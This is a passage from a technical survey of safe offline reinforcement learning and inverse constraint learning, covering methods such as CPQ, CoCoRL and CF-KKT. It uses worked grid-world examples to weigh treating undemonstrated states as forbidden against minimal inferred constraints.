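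More data can lead the rule to block fewer harmless actions but allow more harmful ones. Suppose the delivery robot has 1,000 possible actions, of which 100 are familiar. Five of the familiar actions and 90 of the unfamiliar ones are harmful. The rule blocks 810 harmless actions and allows five harmful ones. If new logs add 400 of the unfamiliar actions, 40 of them harmful, the robot gains 360 harmless actions. But unless the logs also record the harm, the rule now allows 45 harmful actions instead of five, which makes it less safe.

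Whether the rule is worth following depends on how often unfamiliar actions cause harm and how serious that harm is. If taking a harmful action is 100 times as bad as missing a harmless one, the robot does better on average by blocking unfamiliar actions when more than about 1 in 101 of them is harmful. This calculation assumes that refusing an unfamiliar action is safe. But a car that has never driven onto the grass may need to do so to avoid a child in the road, and the rule would then cause the harm.

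An agent can also exceed a limit on total cost while taking only familiar steps. Suppose the robot may incur a cost of at most 25 per trip, and each crossing of a wet strip of floor costs 10. Every recorded trip crosses the strip twice, for a total of 20. The robot could join pieces of different trips into a faster route that crosses three times and costs 30. Each step comes from a trip within the limit, but the whole route exceeds it. To prevent this, an algorithm has to estimate total costs as well as familiarity.

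### Constraints penalized Q-learning

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) proposes an algorithm, CPQ, that treats an action as unsafe if its estimated total cost is above a known limit, l, or if it is unfamiliar. The data may include unsafe behavior as long as the costs are recorded.

A more obvious approach would impose both a cost limit and an ordinary behavior constraint, but Xu and colleagues point out that these can conflict. If half the records come from an unsafe policy, an agent that matches the density of the data will often be unsafe too. Deleting the unsafe runs removes the conflict but also discards high-reward steps that the agent could have safely combined with others.

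CPQ trains a cost critic, which estimates the total future cost Q_c(s, a), and reward critics, which estimate the usual Q-values. It works as follows:

1. A generative network, trained on the recorded actions, checks actions sampled from the current policy and flags the unfamiliar ones.
2. The cost critic learns from recorded costs, with an extra term that pushes up the estimated cost of flagged actions. The push strengthens until their average cost exceeds 1.5 times the limit.
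3. The reward backup counts the value of the next action only if its estimated cost is at most l. Otherwise it counts zero.
4. The policy update uses the same test, so an action whose estimated cost is above the limit is worth zero to the actor.

Suppose the cost limit is 30 and the agent has three options. A familiar action has a cost of 20 and a value of 5, and a recorded but unsafe action has a cost of 45 and a value of 9. An unsupported action has a cost of 10 and a value of 12, but both numbers are guesses. Without step 2, the agent would take the unsupported action. CPQ raises that action's cost to about 45, so only the familiar action keeps its value.

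The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes the method as an extension of CQL to safety, with a similar loss that raises costs instead of lowering values. Xu and colleagues write that simply reversing CQL would raise the cost of every action the policy takes, including familiar ones, so they raise the cost of flagged actions only.

In a table, each backup adds

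(α/2) · ν(a|s) / π_β(a|s)

to the estimated cost, where ν is the distribution of flagged actions and α the strength of the push. With α = 1, a flagged action with ν = 0.5 and a 1 per cent share of the data gains 25. A true cost of 10 becomes 35, which is above the limit. As with CQL, the formula breaks down at a share of zero. The proof that flagged actions end up above the limit therefore covers rare actions but not absent ones, although absent actions are the main reason for the method.

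Xu and colleagues call the cost critic's estimates "distorted" after this step, because the inflated costs spread to familiar actions near the boundary of the data. The method did not work well when they subtracted these costs directly from the rewards, so CPQ uses the costs only to decide which actions pass the test. Actions that fail get a value of zero. As in Gabbianelli and colleagues' setting, this is pessimistic only because rewards are never negative.

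### CPQ's record

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking robots, with a limit on the force applied at the joints to reduce wear on the motors. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe one with high rewards. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than versions of BCQ and BEAR with an added force limit. Its force was sometimes well below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the generative network mistakenly flagging familiar actions as unfamiliar. Such mistakes make the agent give up reward to avoid harmless actions, as it also does when it avoids harmless actions that really are unfamiliar.

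CPQ did less well in broader tests. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a collection of 38 tasks in robot control and driving with more than 75,000 recorded runs, and included CPQ in its comparison of methods. Li and colleagues list the best specialized method from that comparison for each of their 16 tasks. CPQ is listed for one task, with a cost 31 per cent above the limit. BCQ with a cost limit, one of the methods CPQ was meant to improve on, is listed for four, and a method that predicts actions from a sequence of past states, rewards and costs is listed for seven.

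The benchmark's definition of safety is also fairly loose. According to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers train each method at three cost limits with three random seeds, and call an agent safe if its average cost is below the limit. An agent that has no cost in nine runs and a cost of 300 in the tenth averages 30, so it would count as safe under a limit of 40. An average is a reasonable way to measure motor wear, but the tenth run matters more if the agent is a robot near a loading dock.

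Later methods still raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises cost estimates and lowers reward estimates for both unsafe and unfamiliar samples. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates may be too high but argues that overestimating them helps the policy avoid danger. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a sequence model with learned estimates of reward and cost, and report better results than strong earlier methods across the 38 DSRL tasks. They describe safety, reward and closeness to the data as three competing objectives. If staying close to the data were enough for safety, safety and closeness to the data would not compete.

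### Filters for unfamiliar states

A robot can also apply the rule while it is operating. A safety filter is a separate program that checks each action another policy proposes and replaces it if it would lead to failure. The filter has to look ahead because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. If the delivery robot needs half a meter to stop from full speed, it can no longer avoid driving off the dock when it is 40 centimeters from the edge and heading toward it at that speed.

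Such a filter needs a list of failures, and a hazard that nobody recorded won't be on it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this by also counting unfamiliar states as failures. The filter then brakes half a meter before unmapped floor, just as it does before the edge of the dock. It doesn't otherwise restrict the task policy, so an engineer can add it to a policy that was not trained pessimistically.

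The filter can make the same two errors as any other rule based on familiarity, and it also needs a safe action to substitute. Braking usually works for a delivery robot, but a drone can't simply stop its motors.

### Avoiding the unknown when the reward is incomplete

AI safety researchers have proposed similar rules for a different reason. Designers can't list everything they want an agent to avoid. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who tests a robot on a map of dirt paths and grass. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't mention, and a robot that follows the reward as written drives straight through it.

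Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that leads to good behavior on the training map, and it infers which true rewards would make that choice likely. Suppose she had two rewards to choose from. The first leads to a route with no grass and the second to a route across four squares of it, and she chose the first. If the true reward subtracts 1 point for each square of grass, a nearly rational designer would choose the first about 98 per cent of the time, since 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98. If grass doesn't matter, she would choose it half the time. If the robot initially considers these two cases equally likely, its estimate of the probability that grass matters rises to about 66 per cent.

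Neither route contains lava, so the designer's choice gives no evidence about its value. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, a report on a 2017 machine learning conference, explains that the agent considers a reward for seeking lava as likely as one for avoiding it. This uncertainty alone would not keep the robot away. Suppose a square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and crossing it saves 2 points of travel. The average result is +2, so a robot that maximizes the average takes the shortcut. The worst result is −8, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their inference with risk-averse planning, which led the robot to avoid the lava in their simulated grids.

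The robot would avoid a harmless bridge for the same reason. But the method defines the unknown differently from offline reinforcement learning. If the training map had a patch of gravel in a far corner that no sensible route crossed, gravel would be familiar, but its value would still be uncertain because the designer's choice never depended on it. The method is based on whether the designer's choice gives evidence about a thing's value, which is more relevant to safety than whether the thing appears in the data.

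### Learning beside a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealized agent that judges its options by the worst of the world models it considers plausible. The agent can hand control to a mentor, because it avoids new things and needs some other way to learn. The paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The designer doesn't need to define "bad", because the guarantee covers harmless events as well as bad ones. The agent also does at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

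Using a mentor makes this proposal more useful than relying on a fixed dataset would, because a person can try something new and so create a precedent. But the guarantee covers only unprecedented events, not harmful ones that have happened before. The agent is also impossible to build for realistic problems. The paper says it can be computed only when the set of world models is very simple, and offers the agent as a guide for practical approximations.

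### When the trusted policy is only a model

A more practical proposal is to let an agent pursue reward but penalize it for departing from a trusted policy. This is the KL penalty from BRAC, which developers also use to train language models. The model first learns to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it, while the penalty keeps it near its original behavior. Korbak and Perez (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the result is equivalent to treating the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. A strong enough reward can therefore outweigh any prior probability above zero.

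Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty is unreliable for advanced agents because it measures distance from a model of the trusted policy. A careful model gives some probability to actions that the trusted person would never take, because it can't rule them out.

A simple calculation shows the problem, although their proof is far more general. Suppose a model estimates the chance of an action by the rule of succession, which gives 1/(n + 2) after n similar situations in which the person never took it. After 998 such situations, the probability is 0.001 and the penalty for always taking the action is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. In a completely new situation, n is 0, so the probability is one half and the penalty is about 0.69. The penalty is therefore about ten times weaker where the agent has no precedent, which is where a safety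 rule is most needed. The penalty would be infinite in both cases if it were measured against the person's real policy.

Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result could matter in practice. Their proof concerns models that are properly uncertain. An overconfident model causes the opposite problem. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), the penalty grew extremely fast as the model's predicted spread of actions shrank, and training became unstable. For two bell curves of equal variance whose centers are 0.1 apart, the KL divergence is 0.5 if the variance is 0.01 and 5 if it is 0.001. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the model's confidence, even when that confidence is unjustified.

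Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent then avoids any action that, as far as it can tell, the trusted person might not take. In the new situation above, a probability of one half would count against the action instead of keeping its penalty small. The proposal is still theoretical, and it has a drawback. The less the agent knows about what the person would do, the fewer actions it can take, so in a new situation it might have to stop and ask for help.

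## What follows if every undemonstrated state is treated as forbidden?

The warehouse robot from the earlier example must decide whether the strip of floor that workers never cross is forbidden. The simplest answer, which we can call the strict rule, is to forbid every state missing from the demonstrations.

### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

A safe demonstration shows that the agent may visit the states it contains. By itself it shows nothing about other states, so any constraint that permits the demonstration fits it. Forbidding every undemonstrated state is the strictest such constraint. At the other extreme, a minimal constraint forbids only enough to explain why the expert did not take an option with higher reward.

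The minimal rule works only if the agent knows what "better" means. Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same behavior. Workers might avoid the strip because it is forbidden or because they prefer another route. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraint.

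In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) counted the constraints that fit an expert's demonstrations on a grid of 25 cells. The forbidden cells formed a U, and the expert always took the shortest permitted path. Each cell could be safe or forbidden, so there were 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible constraints before the first demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Constraints that permit them | Constraints that also explain the refused shorter paths |
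|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last column uses the fact that an expert who wants a short path would have taken any shorter one that was allowed. Each shorter path the expert didn't take must therefore contain at least one forbidden cell, although the expert's choice doesn't show which. The last three constraints differ in only two cells, and no task has a shorter path that passes through just one of them.

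Chou and colleagues also prove that refused paths can identify forbidden states only within one step of the edge of a forbidden region. An expert who walks around a large pit gives no separate evidence about its center, because any path to the center crosses the edge first.

### A five-by-five grid

A smaller example shows what each rule costs. A robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on a grid of five columns and five rows. It starts at (1,1), where the first number is the column and the second the row, and its goal is (5,1). The only hazard is at (3,1), in the middle of the straight route. An expert who knows about the hazard goes around it through row 2:

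(1,1) → (1,2) → (2,2) → (3,2) → (4,2) → (5,2) → (5,1)

This takes six moves, while the straight route would take four.

The strict rule forbids the 18 cells the expert did not visit, of which one is the hazard and 17 are safe. Forbidding the safe cells does not lengthen the robot's route on the original task, since the expert's route is already as short as a safe route can be. But if the owner sends the robot to (5,5), it has no permitted route. The robot can reach only six of the 23 safe cells that could serve as a new goal.

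The minimal rule only has to explain why the expert didn't take the straight route. Forbidding any one of (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1) would explain it, and the demonstration doesn't show which one is the hazard. If the robot picks one of the three at random, it will fail to forbid the hazard two times out of three. To be careful, it could forbid all three. That would rule out the hazard and still leave a way to (5,5), but it would also wrongly forbid two safe states.

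Now suppose the expert gives a second demonstration, also of six moves:

(1,1) → (2,1) → (2,2) → (3,2) → (4,2) → (4,1) → (5,1)

This shows that (2,1) and (4,1) are safe, so only the hazard at (3,1) can explain the detour. The minimal rule now gives the right answer. The strict rule still forbids 16 cells, 15 of them wrongly, and (5,5) is still unreachable.

More demonstrations of the same task would not improve the strict rule, because the four shortest safe routes together cover only nine cells. The rule would still forbid the other 15 safe cells, even though five demonstrations would be enough to identify the hazard about 94 per cent of the time if the expert chose among the routes at random.

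The minimal rule has the opposite weakness, because it treats a cell as safe unless forbidding it is needed to explain the demonstrations. After both demonstrations, 32,768 constraints still fit, since any combination of the 15 other unvisited cells might also be forbidden. Suppose (3,4) is a second hazard. No sensible route from (1,1) to (5,1) goes near it, so the demonstrations would look the same. A robot sent to (5,5) that picks at random among the shortest routes avoiding (3,1) would cross (3,4) about 49 per cent of the time. The strict rule would keep the robot out of (3,4), but it would also forbid the trip to (5,5).

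### Why likelihood favors the strict rule

A common way to choose among constraints is to pick the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the expert as somebody who usually, but not always, takes routes with high reward:

P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z

R is the route's total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes. Forbidding more cells removes routes from Z, which raises the probability of every remaining route, including the demonstrated one. If any set of states and actions can be a constraint, the most probable constraint is therefore the one that forbids everything the expert did not do.

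Suppose each move on the five-by-five grid carries a penalty of 1 and a route can have at most six moves. If nothing is forbidden, 18 such routes lead to (5,1). The table shows the probability of the first demonstration under different constraints.

| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4% |
| (3,1), the real hazard | 4 | 25% |
| (2,1) only, or (4,1) only | 3 | 33% |
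| All 18 unvisited cells | 1 | 100% |

The correct constraint does worse than either of the wrong single cells, and much worse than the strict rule.

Scobee and Sastry avoid the extreme result with an algorithm that starts with nothing forbidden and adds constraints one at a time. At each step it forbids the single state, action or feature that rules out predicted routes with the most total probability without ruling out a demonstration. It stops when the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and observed routes, measured by KL divergence, by less than a threshold. This is a practical version of the minimal rule, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on it.

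The algorithm can still go wrong when there are few demonstrations. Given only the first demonstration on the grid, and allowed to forbid only cells, it would forbid (2,1) and (4,1), in either order, and then stop. Both of those cells are safe, and the hazard would still be open. With both demonstrations, it would forbid (3,1) and stop, because none of the other unvisited cells lies on a route of six moves or fewer.

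In tests on a nine-by-nine grid, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm inferred fewer false constraints when they used more demonstrations or a higher threshold. It missed one real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the expert would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed, and its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

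In another experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had already learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so that reward did not explain the detours. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells, and it wrongly marked three cells elsewhere as forbidden. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but might also have added more mistakes. The threshold used, 0.1, had worked well on the synthetic grid, where the researchers knew the true constraints and could count the false ones. An engineer who doesn't know the true constraints can't check the threshold this way, and the same problem arises when choosing the penalty strength in offline learning.

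### A learner that goes everywhere

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give another reason why constraint inference drifts towards the strict rule. They describe it as a game with two players. The policy player looks for a policy with high reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then chooses the cost function c that makes the policy player look as bad as possible compared with the expert, by maximizing

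J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

where J is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π_E is the expert's.

The game can end quickly if the policy player always takes the best permitted route. On the grid, it first takes the straight route, and the constraint player forbids (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1), which the expert never entered. The demonstrated route is then the only six-move route left, so the policy player takes it and the constraint player has nothing more to forbid.

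In practice, many algorithms reward the policy for entropy, which makes its choices more random. If the policy class is flexible enough, such a policy has some chance of visiting every reachable state. Suppose it enters (5,5) once in a thousand runs, and the cost c of each cell can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting c to 1 at (5,5) adds 0.001 to the policy's expected cost and nothing to the expert's, so the constraint player gains by forbidding that cell. The same holds for every other cell the expert didn't visit. Kim and colleagues conclude that the resulting constraint forbids everything the expert didn't do, whether or not it is unsafe, and would probably generalize poorly to a new reward.

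The extent of the constraint therefore depends partly on how widely the learner wanders, which is unrelated to where the hazards are. One remedy, which Scobee and Sastry also considered, is to penalize large constraints. A penalty of 0.01 per forbidden cell would outweigh the gain of 0.001 from forbidding (5,5), but it would also outweigh the gain from forbidding a real hazard that the learner enters equally rarely.

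Kim and colleagues saw the problem in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot could walk through walls but was penalized for doing so. A constraint learned from demonstrations of one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from demonstrations of all ten approximately recovered the real walls.

### CoCoRL: only mixtures of demonstrated behavior

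Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, adopt a form of the strict rule on purpose and prove what it guarantees. Their method, convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning (CoCoRL), applies the rule to whole policies instead of separate states:

1. It describes each demonstrated policy by its expected discounted totals of certain features, such as time spent above the speed limit.
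2. It treats these totals as points in space and finds their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the demonstrations.
3. For a new task, it looks for the policy with the highest reward whose totals fall inside the hull.

The safety guarantee follows from simple averaging. CoCoRL assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights. If two demonstrated policies both keep their expected cost within the limit d, then a mixture with shares λ and 1 − λ satisfies

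λ · J(π₁) + (1 − λ) · J(π₂) ≤ d

For example, if the costs are 20 and 10 and the limit is 25, an equal mixture has a cost of 15. The algorithm doesn't need to be given the costs or the limit, because the inequality holds whatever they are.

The guarantee doesn't involve the reward either. The demonstrations have to be safe, but they don't have to be good, and they can come from people with different goals that nobody recorded. This is an advantage with data such as human driving, where the driver's destination and preferences are often unknown. Scobee and Sastry's method and Kim and colleagues' method both require the reward.

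CoCoRL can also reject an unsafe route that a rule checking each cell separately would allow. The two demonstrations on the grid can be joined into a route that goes up at column 1 and comes down at column 4, using only familiar cells. Suppose that (1,2) and (4,1) each have a cost of 1 and the limit is 1. Each demonstration enters only one of these cells, but the joined route enters both, so its total cost of 2 exceeds the limit. If every cell is a feature, CoCoRL rejects the joined route because no mixture of the two demonstrations enters both cells every time. This is the same problem as in the wet-floor example, and CoCoRL solves it without estimating any costs.

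### Why no larger set is certain to be safe

Lindner and colleagues prove that their safe set is as large as it can be without further assumptions. A constraint that permits only the policies in the hull fits all the demonstrations and forbids every policy outside it.

Knowing the reward would not change this. If a demonstration was the best option under the true constraint, it is still the best after other options are removed. A designer who knows the reward can therefore infer that some undemonstrated behavior is forbidden, but not that any of it is safe. On the grid, the detour proves that at least one of three cells is forbidden, but no number of trips to (5,1) could prove that (5,5) is allowed. To permit anything new, the designer has to assume something about the constraint, for example that it forbids few cells or has a simple shape.

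If the demonstrations are optimal and the rewards are linear in the features, some policies can also be proven unsafe. Lindner and colleagues divide policies on this basis into safe, unsafe and undecided. The strict rule treats unsafe and undecided policies alike, although only the former have been proven unsafe.

They also prove that, with enough demonstrations, this caution eventually stops reducing the robot's performance if the demonstrations come from the same range of tasks as its future work. If the true safe set has 100 corners, the theorem requires about 15,200 demonstrations for a 95 per cent chance that the robot loses no performance on a new task.

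### CoCoRL's experiments

The simpler tests used ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and limits on how often the agent could enter ten other cells. CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three settings: the same kind of task, new goals, and a grid where actions no longer had random effects. The comparison methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward instead of a constraint, all produced unsafe policies.

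Lindner and colleagues also tested CoCoRL on a harder task, driving a car at a simulated four-way intersection. It again stayed consistently within the true safety limits, which allowed collisions in up to 5 per cent of steps, and it earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. It also stayed within those limits when the demonstrations came from traffic with cautious drivers and the test used aggressive ones.

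With few demonstrations, the safe set was small and the search sometimes found no policy inside it. The researchers then used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. Like the safety filters described earlier, the strict rule needs a safe fallback that the demonstrations don't supply.

### The objection about new tasks

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that it makes the learner replay what experts have already done. They argue that such a learner could do extremely badly on a new task.

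This is exactly right when every state-action pair is a separate feature. Expected reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and such a sum is always highest at a corner of the hull. Each corner is a demonstration, so CoCoRL can't earn more than the best demonstrated policy. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best demonstration gives the same result as long as the environment stays the same. In their grid tests, the two approaches performed identically even with new goals. On the five-by-five grid, neither demonstration reaches (5,5), so no mixture of them does.

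One of Lindner and colleagues' driving tests bears on the objection, though they don't discuss it. They trained CoCoRL on demonstrations of cars turning left or right, then rewarded it for going straight. It drove straight safely and performed well, while the method that picked the best demonstration failed because it could only turn.

This success depended on the choice of features. The researchers described the demonstrations by the same four quantities that the true constraints limited: speeding, driving too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road. The simulator had five other features, including one for reaching the goal by going straight. If CoCoRL had used that feature too, it would have forbidden going straight, because every demonstration, and therefore every mixture of them, would have had a value of zero for it. The researchers say that CoCoRL can work with all nine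 features but needs more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to learn that the other five are harmless.

CoCoRL can therefore do something new only where its features don't distinguish it from what was demonstrated. If the designer leaves out a feature that matters for safety, the guarantee no longer holds. Kim and colleagues' method also needs prior knowledge, namely the rewards and a set of candidate constraints that includes the true one.

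### Where the likeness to offline learning fails

Forbidding every undemonstrated state is a support constraint applied to safety, so it has the same limits as other support constraints. For example, every policy that reaches (5,5) has an infinite coverage ratio. But demonstrations of safe behavior differ from an ordinary offline dataset in several ways, which change what the lessons from offline reinforcement learning imply for safety.

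Expert demonstrations cover a narrow range of states because the expert is skilled and careful. A skilled expert has little reason to take anything except the few best routes. In the ExORL experiments, an agent explored to broaden the data, but an expert who must obey a safety constraint can't explore the area around a hazard. Asking for better demonstrations of the same task may therefore make the data even narrower.

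**There are no recorded bad actions.** An offline dataset often contains failures with low rewards, and an algorithm can learn from them which actions to avoid. In constraint inference, every record is an example of permitted behavior. If the demonstrators obeyed the constraint, the robot won't learn a harmful habit from them, as it could from the recorded shortcut that damages a door. But the lack of bad examples also makes some mistakes hard to detect. An engineer can set aside some demonstrations and check whether the inferred constraint permits them. On the grid, the second demonstration would show that the strict rule wrongly forbids (2,1) and (4,1), but no safe demonstration can show that a rule wrongly permits a hazard.

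CQL would penalize the delivery robot's rare right turn equally whether it was rare because of the parcel schedule or a weak floor. When the reward is known and the expert is competent, the demonstration can help tell such cases apart. The expert on the grid took two extra moves to avoid the straight route, which is evidence that the route is unsafe, but lost nothing by staying away from (5,5). The strict rule forbids both the straight route and (5,5), so it discards this difference, which is the most useful information in the demonstration.

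An expert's refusal to take a route is stronger evidence of a hazard when the expert is more reliable. In Scobee and Sastry's model with a penalty of 1 per move, an expert with no hazard to avoid would still choose one of the 17 six-move routes about 70 per cent of the time, so a single detour means little. If the penalty is 3 per move, this falls to about 4 per cent, and a detour is strong evidence that something blocks the straight route.

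People infer constraints to apply them to other tasks, whereas an offline agent usually trains for the task it will perform. For that agent, a value that is too low matters only if the action would have helped with that task. The strict rule's 17 mistakes were harmless on the way to (5,1) but hurt performance when the goal moved. A developer who tested only the trip to (5,1) would have seen perfect performance.

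A constraint that forbids too little is also most dangerous on new tasks. A robot that maximizes reward under an inferred constraint will use any gap that shortens its route, just as maximizing over uncertain values selects overestimates. On the demonstrated task, the expert's refusals give some warning about such gaps. On the way to (5,5), the robot has no refusals to learn from, and its data doesn't distinguish the second hazard at (3,4) from the safe cells around it.

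## What evidence separates the forbidden from the merely undemonstrated?

On the five-by-five grid, the expert's detour was evidence of a hazard, but the expert's absence from (3,4) was not. Researchers have tried to tell such cases apart using demonstrations of different tasks, rewards that the expert passed up, distance from demonstrated behavior, and explicit estimates of uncertainty.

### Several tasks, one constraint

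A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Kim and colleagues use this example to motivate learning one constraint from experts with different goals. Their multi-task method extends the earlier game between a policy player and a constraint player, and assumes that every expert obeys the same constraint. The policy player finds the best policy for each task. The constraint player then considers only cost functions under which every demonstrated expert is safe. It chooses the single one that maximizes the extra cost of these policies over the experts' policies, summed across all tasks.

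Demonstrations of one task can remove false prohibitions that another task leaves in place. A learner that has seen only the trip to (5,1) might forbid (5,3), but an expert who drives through (5,3) on the way to (5,5) shows that it is allowed. New tasks can also reveal hazards. The only shortest route from (3,3) to (3,5) takes two moves, through (3,4). If an optimal expert takes four moves, (3,4) must be forbidden, which no number of trips to (5,1) could establish.

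Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint exactly. A problem with S states and A actions requires S × A optimal experts. Each expert must earn less reward than it could without the constraint, and no expert's policy can be a weighted combination of the others. The grid has 25 cells and four moves, so it would need 100 such experts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are quite strong.

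Their more practical result assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The number of tasks required is of the order of

log(|F|/δ) · (2T)² / ε²

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, T the number of steps in a task, ε the tolerated error in each candidate's average extra cost, and δ the chance of a larger error. Halving ε takes four times as many tasks, while squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the requirement. But the safety guarantee covers only the average over tasks. If one task in a thousand sends the robot through a hazard once, a constraint that misses the hazard adds only 0.001 to the average cost.

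The choice of candidate constraints matters a great deal in the experiments. When Kim and colleagues allowed only linear functions of speed, demonstrations of a single task were enough to recover a simulated robot's speed limit of 0.75 to within 0.006. In the maze with ten tasks, where the constraint was a neural network, a single constraint learned from all the demonstrations recovered the walls, but ten constraints learned separately did not, whether combined by averaging or by taking the strictest value at each point. All ten goals were in the maze's rightmost column, so the result doesn't show how well the constraint would work for goals elsewhere.

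### Rewards the expert passed up

Chou and colleagues rely on paths that score better on the task's objective than the one an optimal expert chose. When a task has too many paths to list, they randomly change a demonstrated path and keep the versions that reach the same goal, score better, and obey the known limits on how the robot moves.

A long path is weak evidence because any of its states could be the forbidden one. If a path scores better than the demonstration but passes through four cells whose safety is unknown, it rules out only the constraints that leave all four open, which is one in 16 of the possibilities. Chou and colleagues therefore also change short pieces of a demonstration while leaving the rest fixed. If a better-scoring path differs from the demonstration in only one cell, that cell must be forbidden, which rules out half of the possible constraints.

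The method can also allow for an imperfect expert, whose path may have a cost up to a fraction δ higher than that of the best allowed path. Another path is then certain to be unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. On the grid, the detour takes six moves and the straight route takes four. If the expert could be 50 per cent worse than optimal, the threshold is 6/1.5, or four moves. The straight route is not below that threshold, so the detour doesn't prove that it is unsafe.

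For people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues used probabilities instead. They treated any path whose cost was less than 90 per cent of the human's as certainly unsafe. Above that level, the assumed probability of a violation fell steadily to zero at the human's own cost. The inferred constraint had larger errors than in their other experiments, which they expected because some paths would be mislabelled.

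### Refusals in recorded data

To generate paths that score better on the task objective, Chou and colleagues need to know how the system moves. ICSDICE, an offline method that Quan, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on recorded behavior instead. According to *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), it uses two fixed datasets, one of expert behavior that obeys the constraint and one from policies that may violate it. From these, ICSDICE constructs a distribution of behavior that earns more reward than the expert's and uses it to identify unsafe regions.

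The learner takes no new actions, but it needs existing recordings of behavior that may be unsafe. In the warehouse, ICSDICE would need logs of robots or people crossing the strip that workers avoid. If the strip is dangerous, collecting those logs could cause the harm the constraint is meant to prevent.

### Counterfactual KKT

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), simulates the missing shortcuts. It is named partly after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best point that a constraint allows. If a small change at that point would raise the reward, the constraint must be blocking the change. For example, a driver who is in a hurry but holds a steady 50 kilometers per hour is probably at a speed limit.

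Write c ≤ 0 for "allowed" and r for the reward. Leaving out the terms for how the system moves, the conditions are

∇r = λ∇c, with λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0

where ∇ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase. Well inside the allowed region, c is below zero, so λ must be zero and no small change can raise the reward. At the boundary, λ can be positive, and the direction that raises the reward leads straight into the forbidden region.

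These conditions apply only at demonstrated points, which are all safe. To get evidence about other behavior, CF-KKT works as follows:

1. It trains a model of the system's movement on the expert's recorded transitions, and a value network on the returns that the expert went on to earn from each state.
2. It selects stretches of 24 consecutive expert steps and adds random noise to the actions, producing 64 altered versions of each stretch.
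3. It simulates every altered version, and the expert's original actions, from the same starting state.
4. It scores each simulation by the reward over the 24 steps plus the discounted value of the final state, and keeps the altered versions that score higher than the original.
5. It trains a constraint network so that the average of c over each kept simulation is above zero, while c on the expert's data stays at or below zero and roughly satisfies the KKT conditions.

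A lemma justifies step 4. Suppose the expert's trajectory has the highest return of any allowed trajectory, the model is exact, and the value of the final state is the most the agent could still earn without breaking the constraint. Then any altered version that scores higher than the original must break the constraint at some step. Otherwise, the agent could follow the altered version, continue from its final state in the best allowed way, and earn a higher return than the expert without breaking the constraint, which contradicts the first assumption.

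The lemma fails if the expert is good but not optimal. Suppose the expert earns 80 from some state onward, but a safe route would earn 85. CF-KKT could simulate that route and, because it scores higher, train the network to forbid it.

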